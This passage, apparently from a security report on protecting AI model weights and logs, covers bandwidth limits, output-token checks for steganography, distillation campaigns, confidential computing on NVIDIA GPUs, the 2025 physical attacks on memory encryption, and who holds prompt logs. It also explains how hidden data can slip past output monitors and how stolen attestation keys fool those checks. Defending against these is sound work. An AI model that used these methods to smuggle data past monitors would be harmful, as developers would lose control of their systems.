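The paper's headline claim, that compression turns months into days, applies to the service that sends text and images. Compression also makes an attacker more likely to finish undetected. Brown and colleagues assume a 0.1% chance of detection each day. At that rate, compression raises the chance of finishing undetected from about 0.25% to 83% for the service that sends only text.

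These are rough estimates. The 32-fold compression is slightly greater than any in the exam results, and the daily chance of detection is a guess that stays the same however much data the intruder moves. That fixed chance makes the last rows of the table too favourable to the thief, because suddenly hiding a whole model in a server's video output would probably attract attention.

Still, a developer that sends images and audio from the same machines as its language model loses most of the protection of a bandwidth limit. Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating the two. The machines with the language model's weights would then need to send out only text, and the developer could cap their bandwidth at what text requires. Separation is much easier to plan before building the service than to add afterwards.

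They also tested three changes to the weights themselves. One was extra training to make the weights harder to compress, which increased the compressed size by only 3 to 10%. Another was to keep rearranging the weights in ways that don't affect the model's answers, so that fragments stolen on different days wouldn't fit together. An attacker can undo much of this rearrangement with standard linear algebra. Brown and colleagues recovered a single layer easily, though recovering a whole model seemed much harder.

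The third was a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records where and when the developer made that copy. It wouldn't stop a theft, but it could show the developer which server to investigate. Adding a watermark to a single layer took a tenth of a second, and the watermark survived further training on 1.2 million tokens. A thief repairing a compressed copy would probably train on far more tokens, and Brown and colleagues didn't test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark.

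### Checking answers for hidden data

Defenders can also slow a thief by reducing the share of each answer that can carry stolen data. Simple filters catch long strings of numbers or very odd text, but they miss good steganography, which hides data in the word choice of an answer that looks normal to the customer. An accomplice then recovers the data from those words.

Rinberg and colleagues proposed a stricter check in November 2025. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the serving program picks one using random numbers. Those numbers come from a starting value called a seed, so anyone with the same model, prompt and seed should get the same answer. Small rounding differences change a few of the choices, but in the team's experiments they left the next token uncertain only about 2% of the time.

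A separate server can rerun a random sample of answers and look for tokens that the model shouldn't have chosen. An intruder can hide data only where the check would accept more than one token. If it would accept *k* tokens, the choice between them carries at most log₂ *k* bits, which is zero for one token and one bit for two. The sum of these amounts is the most data an intruder can hide, whatever method they use.

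They tested four open models of 3 to 30 billion weights on 500 real chat prompts. With one 30-billion-weight model, a thief could use less than 0.5% of the answers' capacity, which slows theft at least 200-fold. Stealing the one-terabyte model from their example would take more than 200 days uncompressed, instead of one. Tenfold compression would cut that to about 20 days.

This result is a limit on how much a thief could send undetected. The experiments don't show what share of attempted thefts the check would catch. The false alarm rate is also unclear, because it is given as below 1% in the paper's abstract and 0.01% in its introduction. If these are rates per token, investigators would face about five false alarms in every 500-token answer at 1%, but only about one in every twenty such answers at 0.01%.

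The limit also depends on strong assumptions:

- The checking server is honest, even though the intruder has already taken over the serving machines.
- Nobody can alter the record of prompts, answers and seeds, or predict which answers the server will recheck.
- Every message that leaves is an answer to a recorded prompt, and the intruder has no other route out, such as the timing of messages.

An intruder might also find prompts that make the model's choices less certain and so leave more room for hidden data. Rinberg and colleagues leave open how much this would help.

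A developer could add the check to a service that is already running. Rechecking an answer takes less computing than producing it, and the checking server hardly interferes with the serving machines. But the check assumes that much of a security architecture is already in place, including trustworthy logs, an isolated server and control over every route by which data can leave. Without these, every sampled answer could pass while the weights left by another route. Rinberg and colleagues say that their system isn't enough on its own.

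### What the answers give away

The measures so far are meant to stop a thief who breaks in to steal the weights. Customers can learn about a model without breaking in, because every answer depends on its weights.

If a model is simple enough, all its weights can be worked out from its answers. In 2016, researchers recovered the exact weights of a logistic classifier, a basic statistical model, through the programming interface that its customers used. Large language models have far more weights, and each answer depends on them in a more complicated way. Even so, Brown and colleagues note in reviewing earlier work that another group recovered the exact final layer of a production language model in 2024 without training a model of their own. The final layer, which is the closest to what customers see, turns the model's internal calculations into scores for the possible next tokens. The attack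 did not recover the earlier layers, which hold most of a large model's weights.

Distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers, is a more practical way to profit from those answers. The rival doesn't get the original weights and still needs computing power and a model to train. Brown and colleagues say that models copied this way usually perform much worse than the original. A rival can still save time and money by using the answers alongside its own research.

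Bandwidth limits don't help here, because the answers are the traffic that the developer wants to let through. An attacker also has much less to move, since a billion words of English take up about 6 gigabytes, less than 1% of a one-terabyte model. A check for hidden data would find nothing wrong, because the answers are genuine.

The US government says that Chinese companies are distilling US models on a large scale. OpenAI and Anthropic made the accusation in early 2026, naming firms that included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, and a White House memo followed in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The most detailed accusation is in an advisory published in September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

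The agencies accuse those three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They say Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. They also dispute DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million, saying it leaves out the value of the distilled data. They consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

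The accusation is plausible, but the companies that first made it compete with the ones they accused. PC Gamer reports that the Chinese embassy called the April memo "pure slander". Some of the advisory's dates look wrong. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek may have used it for later versions. Even if the broad claim is true, it doesn't show how much of a Chinese model's ability came from distillation rather than its developer's own work.

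### Why a paying reader is hard to stop

Access control does little to stop a paying customer from using a model's answers to train a rival, because the customer is allowed to read them. The system authenticates the account, confirms that it has paid and sends the reply. The training happens later, on someone else's computers. The developer's terms of use can forbid it, but no check at the time of the request can establish what the customer will do with the answers.

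Such a customer is an unauthorised reader by Saltzer and Schroeder's definition, because the developer doesn't want its answers used this way. Yet the system can check every request, as complete mediation requires, and correctly approve them all. The same would be true of a service that had a full security architecture from its first day, so the problem doesn't come from adding security late or leaving it incomplete.

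Authentication is more useful against customers whom the developer has excluded altogether, such as those in countries it doesn't serve. The agencies say that Chinese companies get around these restrictions through "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that pass on requests and hide where they come from. The companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk, share them among their developers, and switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks one. Checking the identity of whoever opens an account makes these workarounds more expensive, though an intermediary can still present a real person with a real bank card.

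Rate limits have a similar weakness because they usually apply to each account separately. According to the White House memo quoted in ASIS's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’ to Distill AI*, the campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". If 20,000 accounts each received ten pages of text a day, the amount Brown and colleagues take as average, they would collect a billion words in ten days, and none would look unusually busy.

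Providers therefore have to look for patterns across accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists several that the agencies recommend watching for, including round-the-clock use, new subscriptions that reach their maximum almost immediately, and groups of accounts that behave alike. Each provider sees only part of a campaign that runs through several companies, so the agencies also want model developers, cloud platforms and intermediaries to share what they find.

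These measures help against weight theft too. The thief in Brown and colleagues' estimate needs 200,000 accounts, and with a tenth as many, the theft would take ten times as long. Against distillation, the measures mainly raise the rival's costs and delay it. A provider can add account checks and rate limits to a running service at any time, but it can't take back the answers a rival has already collected.

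The agencies also recommend making answers less useful to accounts suspected of distillation. A provider can shorten the model's reasoning, vary its style or quietly send the account to a weaker model. This may not work for long, because distillers have begun testing answers for signs of such treatment, according to the advisory. It also puts honest customers at risk, since some run automated systems all day and will match the suspicious patterns. They may never notice that their answers have become worse, so the provider is less likely to hear about the mistake than if it had blocked their accounts.

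## Can weights stay secret on hardware that someone else controls?

Developers often run their models in other companies' data centres, and some install them on customers' machines. Whoever controls a machine normally controls its operating system and hypervisor, the software that divides the machine among tenants. Both can read the weights once a program has decrypted them.

Confidential computing is meant to keep weights secret on hardware that someone else controls. The model runs inside a trusted execution environment, which the hardware isolates so that the machine's owner and operating system can't read it. The same isolation can hide users' prompts. Ordinary processors offered such environments first, and NVIDIA added them to its AI chips in 2023. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) identifies the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, as the first family of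 graphics processors (GPUs) to support confidential computing.

### From the chip's identity key to the model's answer

Suppose a developer rents a server with an Intel or AMD processor and an NVIDIA GPU. The developer encrypts the weights, sends them to the server and keeps the decryption key. Getting from there to an answer takes six steps.

NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU at the factory. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), a study of the H100, reports that only one security processor on the chip can read this key. The key lets the GPU prove that it is a genuine NVIDIA product. The developer has to trust NVIDIA's factory and trust that nobody has extracted the key since. The key doesn't show who owns the GPU or which building it is in.

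When the machine starts, the hardware computes a short fingerprint of the software it loads, which changes if anyone alters the code. The GPU also checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. A correct fingerprint shows that the machine loaded the expected code, but that code may still be unsafe. For example, a serving program with a flaw that lets customers read its memory will still have the correct fingerprint. The developer therefore still depends on whoever wrote and reviewed the program.

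The third step is attestation, in which the processor and the GPU each sign a report of their measurements. The developer traces the signatures back to the manufacturers and compares the fingerprints with the ones it expects. Its request for the reports should include a fresh random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report. If everything matches, the developer knows what was running at launch. The developer has to keep its list of acceptable fingerprints up to date, or firmware with a known flaw will pass.

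The developer releases the decryption key only after the environment passes attestation, and in a form that only that environment can open. Access depends on which code is running as well as on who requests the key, so a stolen password isn't enough. The system that releases the key becomes as sensitive as the weights, because an intruder who controls it can send the key anywhere.

In the fifth step, the environment decrypts the weights and computes with them. The processor encrypts the memory of the developer's virtual machine with a key that the hypervisor never has. The GPU reserves a protected region of its own memory and blocks outside access to it. The weights must be unencrypted in that region while the GPU uses them, so their secrecy depends on the isolation holding.

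Finally, the answer is encrypted before it leaves the machine. Traffic between the processor and the GPU is also encrypted, since the owner could tap the connection. Encryption keeps the owner from reading the answer, but a compromised program could still hide weights in it, so the developer also needs the bandwidth limits and output checks described earlier.

### What the GPU can't guarantee by itself

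NVIDIA's confidential mode works only with a processor that has its own trusted execution environment. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) lists AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX as the options. This environment holds the weights before they reach the GPU and has full authority to configure it. Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who breaks into the environment effectively defeats the GPU's protection too. They cite a long series of flaws that researchers have found in the AMD and Intel products, and many of these flaws needed firmware updates.

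In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues say that memory isolation and code verification in the newer Blackwell generation still rely on the host processor's environment. They want the accelerator to control its own memory, so that it can block access even by a host with full privileges. They also want it to verify every program it runs, encrypt its links to other accelerators and resist physical tampering. No chip they describe does all of this, and they list as an open question whether suitable accelerators will be available in time.

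Outsiders can't easily check the parts that do exist. NVIDIA has published the source code of some drivers, but most of the confidential mode's components are closed. Gu and colleagues had to work out what these components do by intercepting messages between them and comparing the results with patents. They couldn't establish which of two security processors sets up the protected mode, because NVIDIA named one in a talk and the other in its patents. They consider the difference unimportant for security, since both processors are inside the trusted area. But the uncertainty shows how far the system is from meeting Anderson's third condition for a reference monitor, that it be small enough to analyse completely.

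Part of the complexity comes from adding security to a product already in use. NVIDIA wanted existing programs to run unchanged, so it layered protection over older components. Data moves between the processor and the GPU by several routes, each with its own format and method of protection. Gu and colleagues say that this enlarges the attack surface and makes the guarantees harder to reason about. These drawbacks don't show that the protection fails.

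Large models need several GPUs, so keeping the weights secret also depends on the links between them. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that H100s don't encrypt their direct links, so they have to communicate securely through the host. Blackwell GPUs encrypt these links and let several customers share a server, each renting a separate group of one, two, four or eight GPUs.

In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) ran two customers' environments at once on a Blackwell server, and each environment could see only its own two GPUs. But the host's software configures the switch that connects the GPUs, and attestation doesn't cover that software or its routing tables, so each customer has to trust the server's operator to keep the two pairs of GPUs apart.

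Published descriptions disagree on whether Blackwell encrypts the GPU's own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* says that the B100 introduced this encryption, while Yin and Wang say that only a firewall protects the memory. They cite Gu and colleagues, who tested only the older H100, so the question remains open. It matters mainly if an attacker tries to read the memory inside the GPU package. Gu and colleagues consider such an attack difficult and likely to destroy the chip, and NVIDIA excludes it from its threat model.

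### How much slower is it?

The arithmetic runs at almost full speed. In Yin and Wang's test on a Blackwell B300, a large matrix multiplication ran at 99.8% of its normal speed. The delay comes from communication with the processor. Data moved from the processor to the GPU through a single program connection at about 11 gigabytes per second instead of 55. Small transfers slow down even more because each takes a fixed time to set up, and transfers that normally overlap have to wait for one another.

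*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found a similar delay for commands. Each command from the processor to a B200 took about 16 microseconds in confidential mode and 3.5 without it. Serving software may send nearly 200 commands for each step of an answer, but it can avoid most of the delay by recording the sequence in advance and sending it as one command. In a simplified test, this cut the time per step from 2.4 times normal to 1.04 times.

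The table shows how much throughput confidential mode cost in their tests, with the last row based on Yin and Wang's figures.

| Task | Hardware | Standard software | Tuned software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering requests | One B200 | 34–39% | About 1% |
| Answering requests | Four B200s | not given | About 1.5% |
| Answering requests | Eight B200s | not given | About 3% |
| Training | Eight B200s | not given | 10–13% |
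| Answering requests | One B300 | 21% | 9% |

The two figures for one B200 come from different models, so they show the range better than the effect of tuning. Asad and Grunseid summarise the tuned result as under 1%, but their median across ten combinations of prompt and answer length was 1.2%, and the worst case was 6.5%. The loss is also larger for short answers. With eight GPUs, it was about 14% for answers of 256 tokens and close to 1% for answers of 2,048.

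Yin and Wang put the remaining performance loss on the B300 at about 1% compared with an unprotected server running the same setting. But that setting slows an unprotected server, and the loss is 9% compared with the fastest unprotected setup. A further software change performed better in their tests, but they lost access to the machine before they could repeat the result.

Both pairs of authors work for companies with an interest in confidential computing, Confidential.ai and Phala, and most of Yin and Wang's results are single runs. Still, both found that most of the delay comes from model-serving software written for unprotected GPUs. Developers can fix that software on machines they already have. Training is harder because the GPUs exchange so much data over encrypted links.

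Startup can also be slow. Loading a 120-billion-parameter model took Yin and Wang 287 seconds with the standard software and 8.4 seconds with their own. Asad and Grunseid didn't measure startup or attestation. They measured the protection's overhead but assumed, without testing, that the protection works.

### The 2025 attacks on protected memory

A server's main memory sits on separate modules outside the processor, where someone who opens the case can reach the wiring. In 2025 university researchers published three attacks that use this access to get past the processor's memory encryption.

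WireTap recovered the key that SGX, an older Intel environment, uses to sign attestation reports. Battering RAM exposed memory protected by SGX and defeated attestation on AMD's SEV-SNP. Both attacks worked on DDR4 memory, which DDR5 has largely replaced in newer servers. TEE.fail then took attestation keys from Intel and AMD systems with DDR5 memory. It also used such keys to undermine the confidential mode of NVIDIA GPUs, which relies on the CPU.

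A stolen attestation key is worse than a leak from one machine, because whoever holds it can sign a false report that an unprotected machine is secure. The signature is genuine, so the report passes the developer's checks and the developer releases the decryption key to the thief. The thief is using the chip's identity to gain access, just as they could use a stolen employee credential.

The researchers put the cost of equipment at under $1,000 each for the WireTap and TEE.fail attacks and about $50 for Battering RAM. The attacker also needs physical access to the server and control of its system software, which rules out most outside hackers. But the server's owner has both, and so might a data-centre technician working with someone inside the company. Confidential computing is supposed to protect the weights from these people.

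Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop such physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues likewise say that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Gu and colleagues draw the boundary less clearly. They describe NVIDIA's threat model as including attackers who have physical access to the host, tap the connection to the GPU or remove the GPU. A customer could easily take that to include attacks on the memory modules.

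In October 2026, *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues, 2026) still excluded TEE.fail and Battering RAM from the threats its design addresses. Until the hardware changes, a developer that relies on confidential computing also has to rely on the data centre's locks, cameras and staff. That is reasonable with a large cloud provider whose business depends on its reputation, but much less reasonable when the server belongs to the customer the developer is worried about.

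### Leaving the host processor out

One response is to stop trusting the host processor. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024 in which the accelerator controls its own memory. Its firmware also attests the order in which tasks run, which makes it harder for the host to steal data by combining harmless operations. They recommend that data arrive encrypted and that the accelerator decrypt it only after blocking the host's access. The accelerator then encrypts the results before restoring that access.

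An attacker who had broken the processor's protection would still have to break the accelerator's. That would remove the weakness that TEE.fail exploited in NVIDIA's system. Physical attacks would still be possible, because the weights are readable inside the accelerator. The SL5 draft therefore also asks for tamper protection around the computing cores and memory, which might erase sensitive data when it detects an intrusion. The draft describes Ascend-CC only as a research architecture, and cloud customers can't install such a design on the GPUs they rent.

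### Scrambling the memory

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, June 2026) tries to protect weights with software alone. Serving programs usually store a model's layers in order, in long, continuous stretches of GPU memory, so someone who copies the raw memory can reassemble the model. CloakLM loads the layers in random order and scatters their contents across the memory. It can also fill the connection between processor and GPU with meaningless traffic, which slows copying and makes the real transfers harder to recognise.

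Researchers tested CloakLM by copying a GPU's memory and trying to rebuild the model, assuming the attacker already knew the model's structure. They recovered up to 11 gigabytes of a Llama model in about eight hours with ordinary storage, but couldn't recover even 64 megabytes in that time with CloakLM. CloakLM's meaningless traffic also increased the time to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. The protection added about a second of loading time per gigabyte and no measurable delay to answers.

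The test provides little evidence about a more skilful attacker. CloakLM moves memory in blocks of 2 megabytes, so a 64-megabyte piece has 32 blocks, which can go in about 2.6 × 10^35 different orders. Nobody can try them all, but an attacker may not have to, because the contents of a block might show which others belong next to it. Jain and colleagues tested a method that tries different orders, not one that looks for such clues. In their other experiment, on tapped traffic, they imitated the tapping device in software and used a small image classifier as the target.

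CloakLM also relies on the serving machine's operating system, hypervisor and drivers being trustworthy. It is designed to protect against other users of the same infrastructure and people who tap the hardware, so a server owner who controls the hypervisor can defeat it. Jain and colleagues call their goal "cost imposition, not secrecy". They recommend using CloakLM alongside confidential computing, but did not test the two together. Its extra traffic might compete for bandwidth on the encrypted connection that already slows confidential GPUs.

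### Models on customers' devices

Weights are harder to keep secret on phones, cameras and industrial machines, because the developer hands over the hardware. Many of these devices' processors have Arm TrustZone, which divides the device into a normal side, where the operating system and apps run, and a secure side whose memory they can't read. Vandenberghe and colleagues used TrustZone to protect small AI models from an attacker with complete control of the operating system.

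Before shipping the device, the developer burns a secret key into fuses that only the secure side can read. The developer encrypts and signs each model, and the secure side checks the signature, decrypts the model and runs it. The device can start without an internet connection because it already holds the key. No attestation takes place, so the developer gets no later proof of what the device is running and has to trust the setup.

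Image recognition ran about 6% slower on the secure side than on the normal side when both versions ran in WebAssembly, a portable format that makes it easier to move programs to the secure side. Ordinary code on the normal side was about twice as fast as either version.

The size limits matter more. The secure side can't use the GPU or run several threads at once, and a directly translated version of the image model failed to load there because the program was about 15 megabytes. Even the 64-megabyte fragment from the CloakLM test is more than four times that size.

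The threat model is also a poor fit for a device in a customer's hands, because Vandenberghe and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signals such as timing or power use. The owner can try both for as long as they like. The design is therefore useful against malware and remote intruders but gives much less assurance against the owner.

### Which protections need new chips?

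Even a control that someone switches on in software may depend on features that the manufacturer had to build in years earlier.

| Protection | Hardware it needs | What software can add later |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing on one GPU | Hopper or newer, with a supporting processor | Turning it on and tuning the serving program |
| Encrypted links between GPUs | Blackwell or newer | Dividing the model so that less data crosses the links |
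| Isolation that the accelerator controls | A new accelerator design | Checks on the programs it runs |
| Memory encryption that resists the 2025 attacks | New processors | No full substitute |
| CloakLM | Existing GPUs | The whole protection, in about 300 lines of code |
| Protected models on edge devices | TrustZone and a key in the device's fuses | Programs for the secure side and encrypted models |

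The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked confidential computing fourth among priorities in AI security. A tamper-proof hardware module for weights, which would also need new hardware, ranked eighth. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to test a sample of accelerators on delivery to confirm that the host can't read protected memory and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.

A company that already owns H100s can still adopt confidential computing, because NVIDIA built the identity key and memory firewall into them. It can also improve the software around them. Yin and Wang suggest moving the program that controls the GPU switch into an environment that customers can attest, which would close part of the gap on shared Blackwell servers. No update can put an identity key into an older chip or change the encryption circuit inside a processor. The developer can keep its most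 valuable weights off machines with those limits, or put the machines in a building it controls.

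## Who can read the logs of prompts, answers and tool calls?

Logs can end up in more places than model weights, which a developer wants to copy as little as possible. Each company that handles a request may keep its own copy of the log and decide who can read it. The person who typed the request may know about only one or two of these companies.

### The copies that one request leaves

Suppose a bank employee asks an AI agent to find a customer's complaint in the bank's email and open a ticket with an outside support service. The application records the question and sends it to the model provider with a list of tools. The model returns a call to the mailbox search tool. The application runs the search and sends the email to the provider, which now has the customer's email as well as the employee's question. Many applications resend the whole conversation at every step, so an email found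 at the start of a ten-step task can appear in about ten log entries. The support service then receives a summary for the ticket.

| Who holds a copy | Who can read it | For how long | Under what rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The application | The user, the bank's administrators, sometimes the software vendor's staff | Often until someone deletes it | The bank's settings and its contract with the vendor |
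| The model provider | Automated safety systems, and approved staff in some cases | Usually up to 30 days, but years for some flagged content | The provider's terms |
| The hosting company | Its systems, and staff where its terms allow | Varies by service | The cloud contract |
| Analytics and monitoring services | The bank's engineers and security team, sometimes the service's staff | Whatever the bank has chosen | The service's contract |
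| The tool's owner | Its administrators and support staff | Varies by tool | The tool owner's own policy |

The application's copy often lasts longest. According to Anthropic, Claude Enterprise, its product for large organisations, keeps data indefinitely unless the customer sets a limit. Anthropic's *API and data retention* adds that the system companies use for compliance checks keeps transcripts for six years by default when sessions run on employees' own machines, for example in the programming tool Claude Code.

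The hosting company's role depends on how the bank buys the model. If the bank uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon processes the data under Amazon's own terms. Other companies may handle a request without storing it. OpenAI uses Cloudflare, a network company, to decrypt requests sent to its US and European regional addresses, so Cloudflare's machines handle the readable text before it reaches the model.

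Monitoring copies are easy to forget because engineers set them up to find faults. Anthropic can export a record of each step to a service that the customer chooses, and that service's retention and access rules then apply. Anthropic says customers can also send Claude activity to outside security platforms. Tool owners also set their own rules for the data they receive, and OpenAI warns that anything sent to a Model Context Protocol server falls under that server's retention policy. Even when an agent only fetches a web page, the publisher learns which address it requested.

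The model provider's promise to store nothing therefore covers only one row of the table. The bank would need a similar promise from every other party in the table, or would have to prevent sensitive text from reaching them.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. They can include prompts, answers and the results of automated safety checks. OpenAI can keep them longer if the law requires it or if it needs them to protect its services or other people. Some features also need to store data to work. OpenAI keeps responses from its main programming interface for at least 30 days by default, and stored conversations until the customer deletes them.

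OpenAI's business terms in 2025 let authorised employees read stored data for engineering support, abuse investigations and legal compliance. Outside contractors could also read it to check for misuse.

Approved OpenAI customers can get zero data retention, which keeps their content out of the abuse logs. It also overrides any request to store a response, so a programmer can't turn storage back on by mistake. Features that need stored data still keep it, and OpenAI still keeps images that its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review them.

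Anthropic's standard terms are similar, though its pages describe them slightly differently. *How long do you store my organization’s data?* says the company deletes prompts and answers sent through its API within 30 days. Its developer documentation says the company doesn't retain conversation content by default, except for its most capable models. Customers for whom the difference matters should check their contracts.

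Anthropic can keep flagged conversations much longer, for up to two years, and their safety scores for up to seven. The two-year period can apply even to customers with zero retention, and Anthropic keeps safety-classifier results for them too. For consumer accounts, as of October 2025, Anthropic kept chats for up to five years if the user allowed training on them. Google's 2025 terms for its Gemini app allowed it to keep chats for up to three years if human reviewers had seen them.

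Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required conversations with its Covered Models, which include Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to be kept for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that staff can't read these conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in cases such as a safety flag, and each access goes into a log that the reviewers can't alter.

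The restrictions also differ in what happens when a programmer makes a mistake. In Anthropic's mode for health data covered by the US privacy law HIPAA, the system refuses requests for most features outside the agreement, which mostly follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. Under zero retention, such requests usually go through and the feature's ordinary retention rules apply, so protection depends on the programmer having read the documentation. For instance, adding code execution to an agent can leave data in a container for up to 30 days.

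### Storing less and limiting who reads it

The simplest control is to log less. To find out why an agent is slow, an engineer needs each tool's name, running time and any error code, but rarely the text of an email the agent read. Anthropic's export follows this idea by letting customers in the health mode send out such metadata. Metadata can still be sensitive, since a call to a fraud-reporting tool may indicate a fraud report even without the text.

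Software can also remove secrets before the application writes the log. Passwords for programs often have a recognisable format, so a filter can replace each one with a label. Giving a customer the same label every time lets an engineer follow them through the log without learning who they are. The filter has to run before the first copy exists, because cleaning the main log won't remove a password from a monitoring service that has already received it. It also has to cover fields that people don't usually think of as content. For example, Anthropic tells health customers not to put patient information in the templates that define an answer's format, because it caches those templates separately with weaker protection.

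Filters are much worse at catching details that identify a person indirectly than at catching names. In 2006 AOL released about 20 million searches after replacing usernames with numbers, and New York Times reporters identified one user from her searches. Conversations with a chatbot usually contain more detail than searches.

Encrypting each customer's logs with a separate key limits the damage if one key leaks. Typically, a data key encrypts the records and a master key encrypts the data key. Destroying the master key makes every encrypted copy unreadable, including old backups. A customer that holds the master key can also cut off the provider's access. However, the provider's software must decrypt whatever it analyses, so an intruder who controls that software may be able to read the records.

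Short retention limits how far back an intruder can read. Someone who has access to a 30-day log for ten days can collect about 40 days of conversations. If the log goes back two years, the same intruder can collect about 740 days. With zero retention, the intruder could collect only the ten days of live traffic, and only by intercepting it.

Staff sometimes need to read a conversation, for example to investigate a fraud report. With time-limited access, an employee requests a particular conversation and gives a reason, someone else approves the request, and the permission expires after perhaps an hour. The system logs what the employee opened. This discourages staff from opening conversations out of curiosity only if somebody checks the log, and the provider may not be the best party to check it. Eligible Anthropic customers can choose to receive access logs, so they can check whether each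 access matches a reason they know about.

### Showing staff only aggregates

Staff can answer many questions about logs without reading any conversations. Anthropic's Clio, published in December 2024, was an early system for finding out what people use a model for without showing staff the text. A model extracts features such as topic and language from each conversation. Software groups similar conversations, and the model, instructed to leave out private details, describes each group. Clio then drops groups with too few accounts or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for anything that could identify someone.

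In a test on about 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Its privacy protection is harder to measure because it depends partly on a model following instructions, and a description could still reveal private information that Clio's checks miss.

Anthropic went on to use Clio for its Economic Index, a series of reports on AI at work that began in February 2025. OpenAI and academic economists used automated classifiers on more than a million ChatGPT conversations that year, so that researchers didn't have to read them. Google researchers proposed a stricter system called Urania, which uses differential privacy. This technique adds random noise so that including any one record can change the probability of a result only slightly. In its basic form, for any possible set of results *S* and any two collections *D* and *D′* that differ by one record:

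Pr[result from *D* is in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result from *D′* is in *S*]

In differential privacy, a smaller ε means stronger privacy and more noise. If ε is 0.1, adding or removing one record changes the probability of any given result by at most about 11%.

Aggregates work well for product research but less well for security, because the noise and minimum group sizes hide rare cases such as one attacker planning a break-in. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, a small number of authorised staff can trace a suspicious group back to individual accounts. That is reasonable for an abuse team, but it removes the main privacy protection.

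### Services that the operator is meant to be unable to read

Apple took a different approach with Private Cloud Compute in 2024. When an iPhone needs a larger model than it can run, it checks the server's attestation, the signed statement of its software described in the previous section, against a public list. The phone then encrypts the request so that only approved servers can open it. The server deletes the request after answering. Apple left out the tools administrators usually use to log in to a running server, and allows only predefined logs and measurements to leave it.

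Meta announced a similar service for WhatsApp in April 2025, and Google announced Private AI Compute that November. Outsiders can examine some of the software, so the privacy promise doesn't depend only on staff policy. It still depends on the hardware, and designs built on ordinary server processors may be vulnerable to the physical attacks of 2025.

The protection covers only the service's own copy of a conversation. If an agent in such a service opens a ticket with an outside company, that company can read what the agent sends. The operator also cannot search old conversations for signs of an attack unless it builds an automated reviewer into the protected system.

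### An open database, a court order and encrypted traffic

In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, found a database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could query without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including readable chat histories and secret keys. A visitor could also have changed the data. DeepSeek closed the database soon after Wiz reported it, but it isn't publicly known whether anyone else had found it first.

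Even if the chatbot's login page worked perfectly, the database offered another way to reach the same conversations, so the system lacked complete mediation. Closing that route took one late change and no new architecture, but it couldn't undo any copying by earlier visitors and wouldn't have revealed a second open database.

A court can give outsiders access to logs that their owner has secured. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for using their work, and wanted ChatGPT's answers as evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The order did not affect business customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no logs of theirs to preserve. The requirement to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, with exceptions, but OpenAI still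 had to keep those it had already saved.

The next dispute was over who could read the logs. *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (Lee, 2026) reports that the publishers first asked for 120 million logs, then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI later proposed to hand over only the conversations that involved the publishers' works. Judge Wang refused because other conversations could help show whether ChatGPT competes with newspapers. Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. He accepted that users had sincere privacy interests, but thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting use of the evidence protected them well enough. He also noted that users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily.

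The court order probably protects users better than the removal of names, given what happened with AOL's searches. Even so, millions of conversations became available to readers the users had never considered. It is hard to say whether these readers are unauthorised in Saltzer and Schroeder's terms, because the court has given them a right to read the conversations against the wishes of OpenAI and probably of many users.

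In July 2026 the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting conversations and concealing its search tools (Law360, *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). OpenAI denied breaking the preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*). By 2 November the parties were waiting for a summary judgment ruling, which could decide issues without a trial (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). Deleting logs promptly protects a company's users, but the company may have to stop once a lawsuit begins.

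An eavesdropper may be able to guess the topic of a conversation without access to a log. Chatbots usually send an answer a few words at a time, and encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the packets that carry them. In November 2025 Microsoft researchers described an attack called Whisper Leak, which guesses the topic from these patterns. An internet provider or someone on the same Wi-Fi network could collect the packet data.

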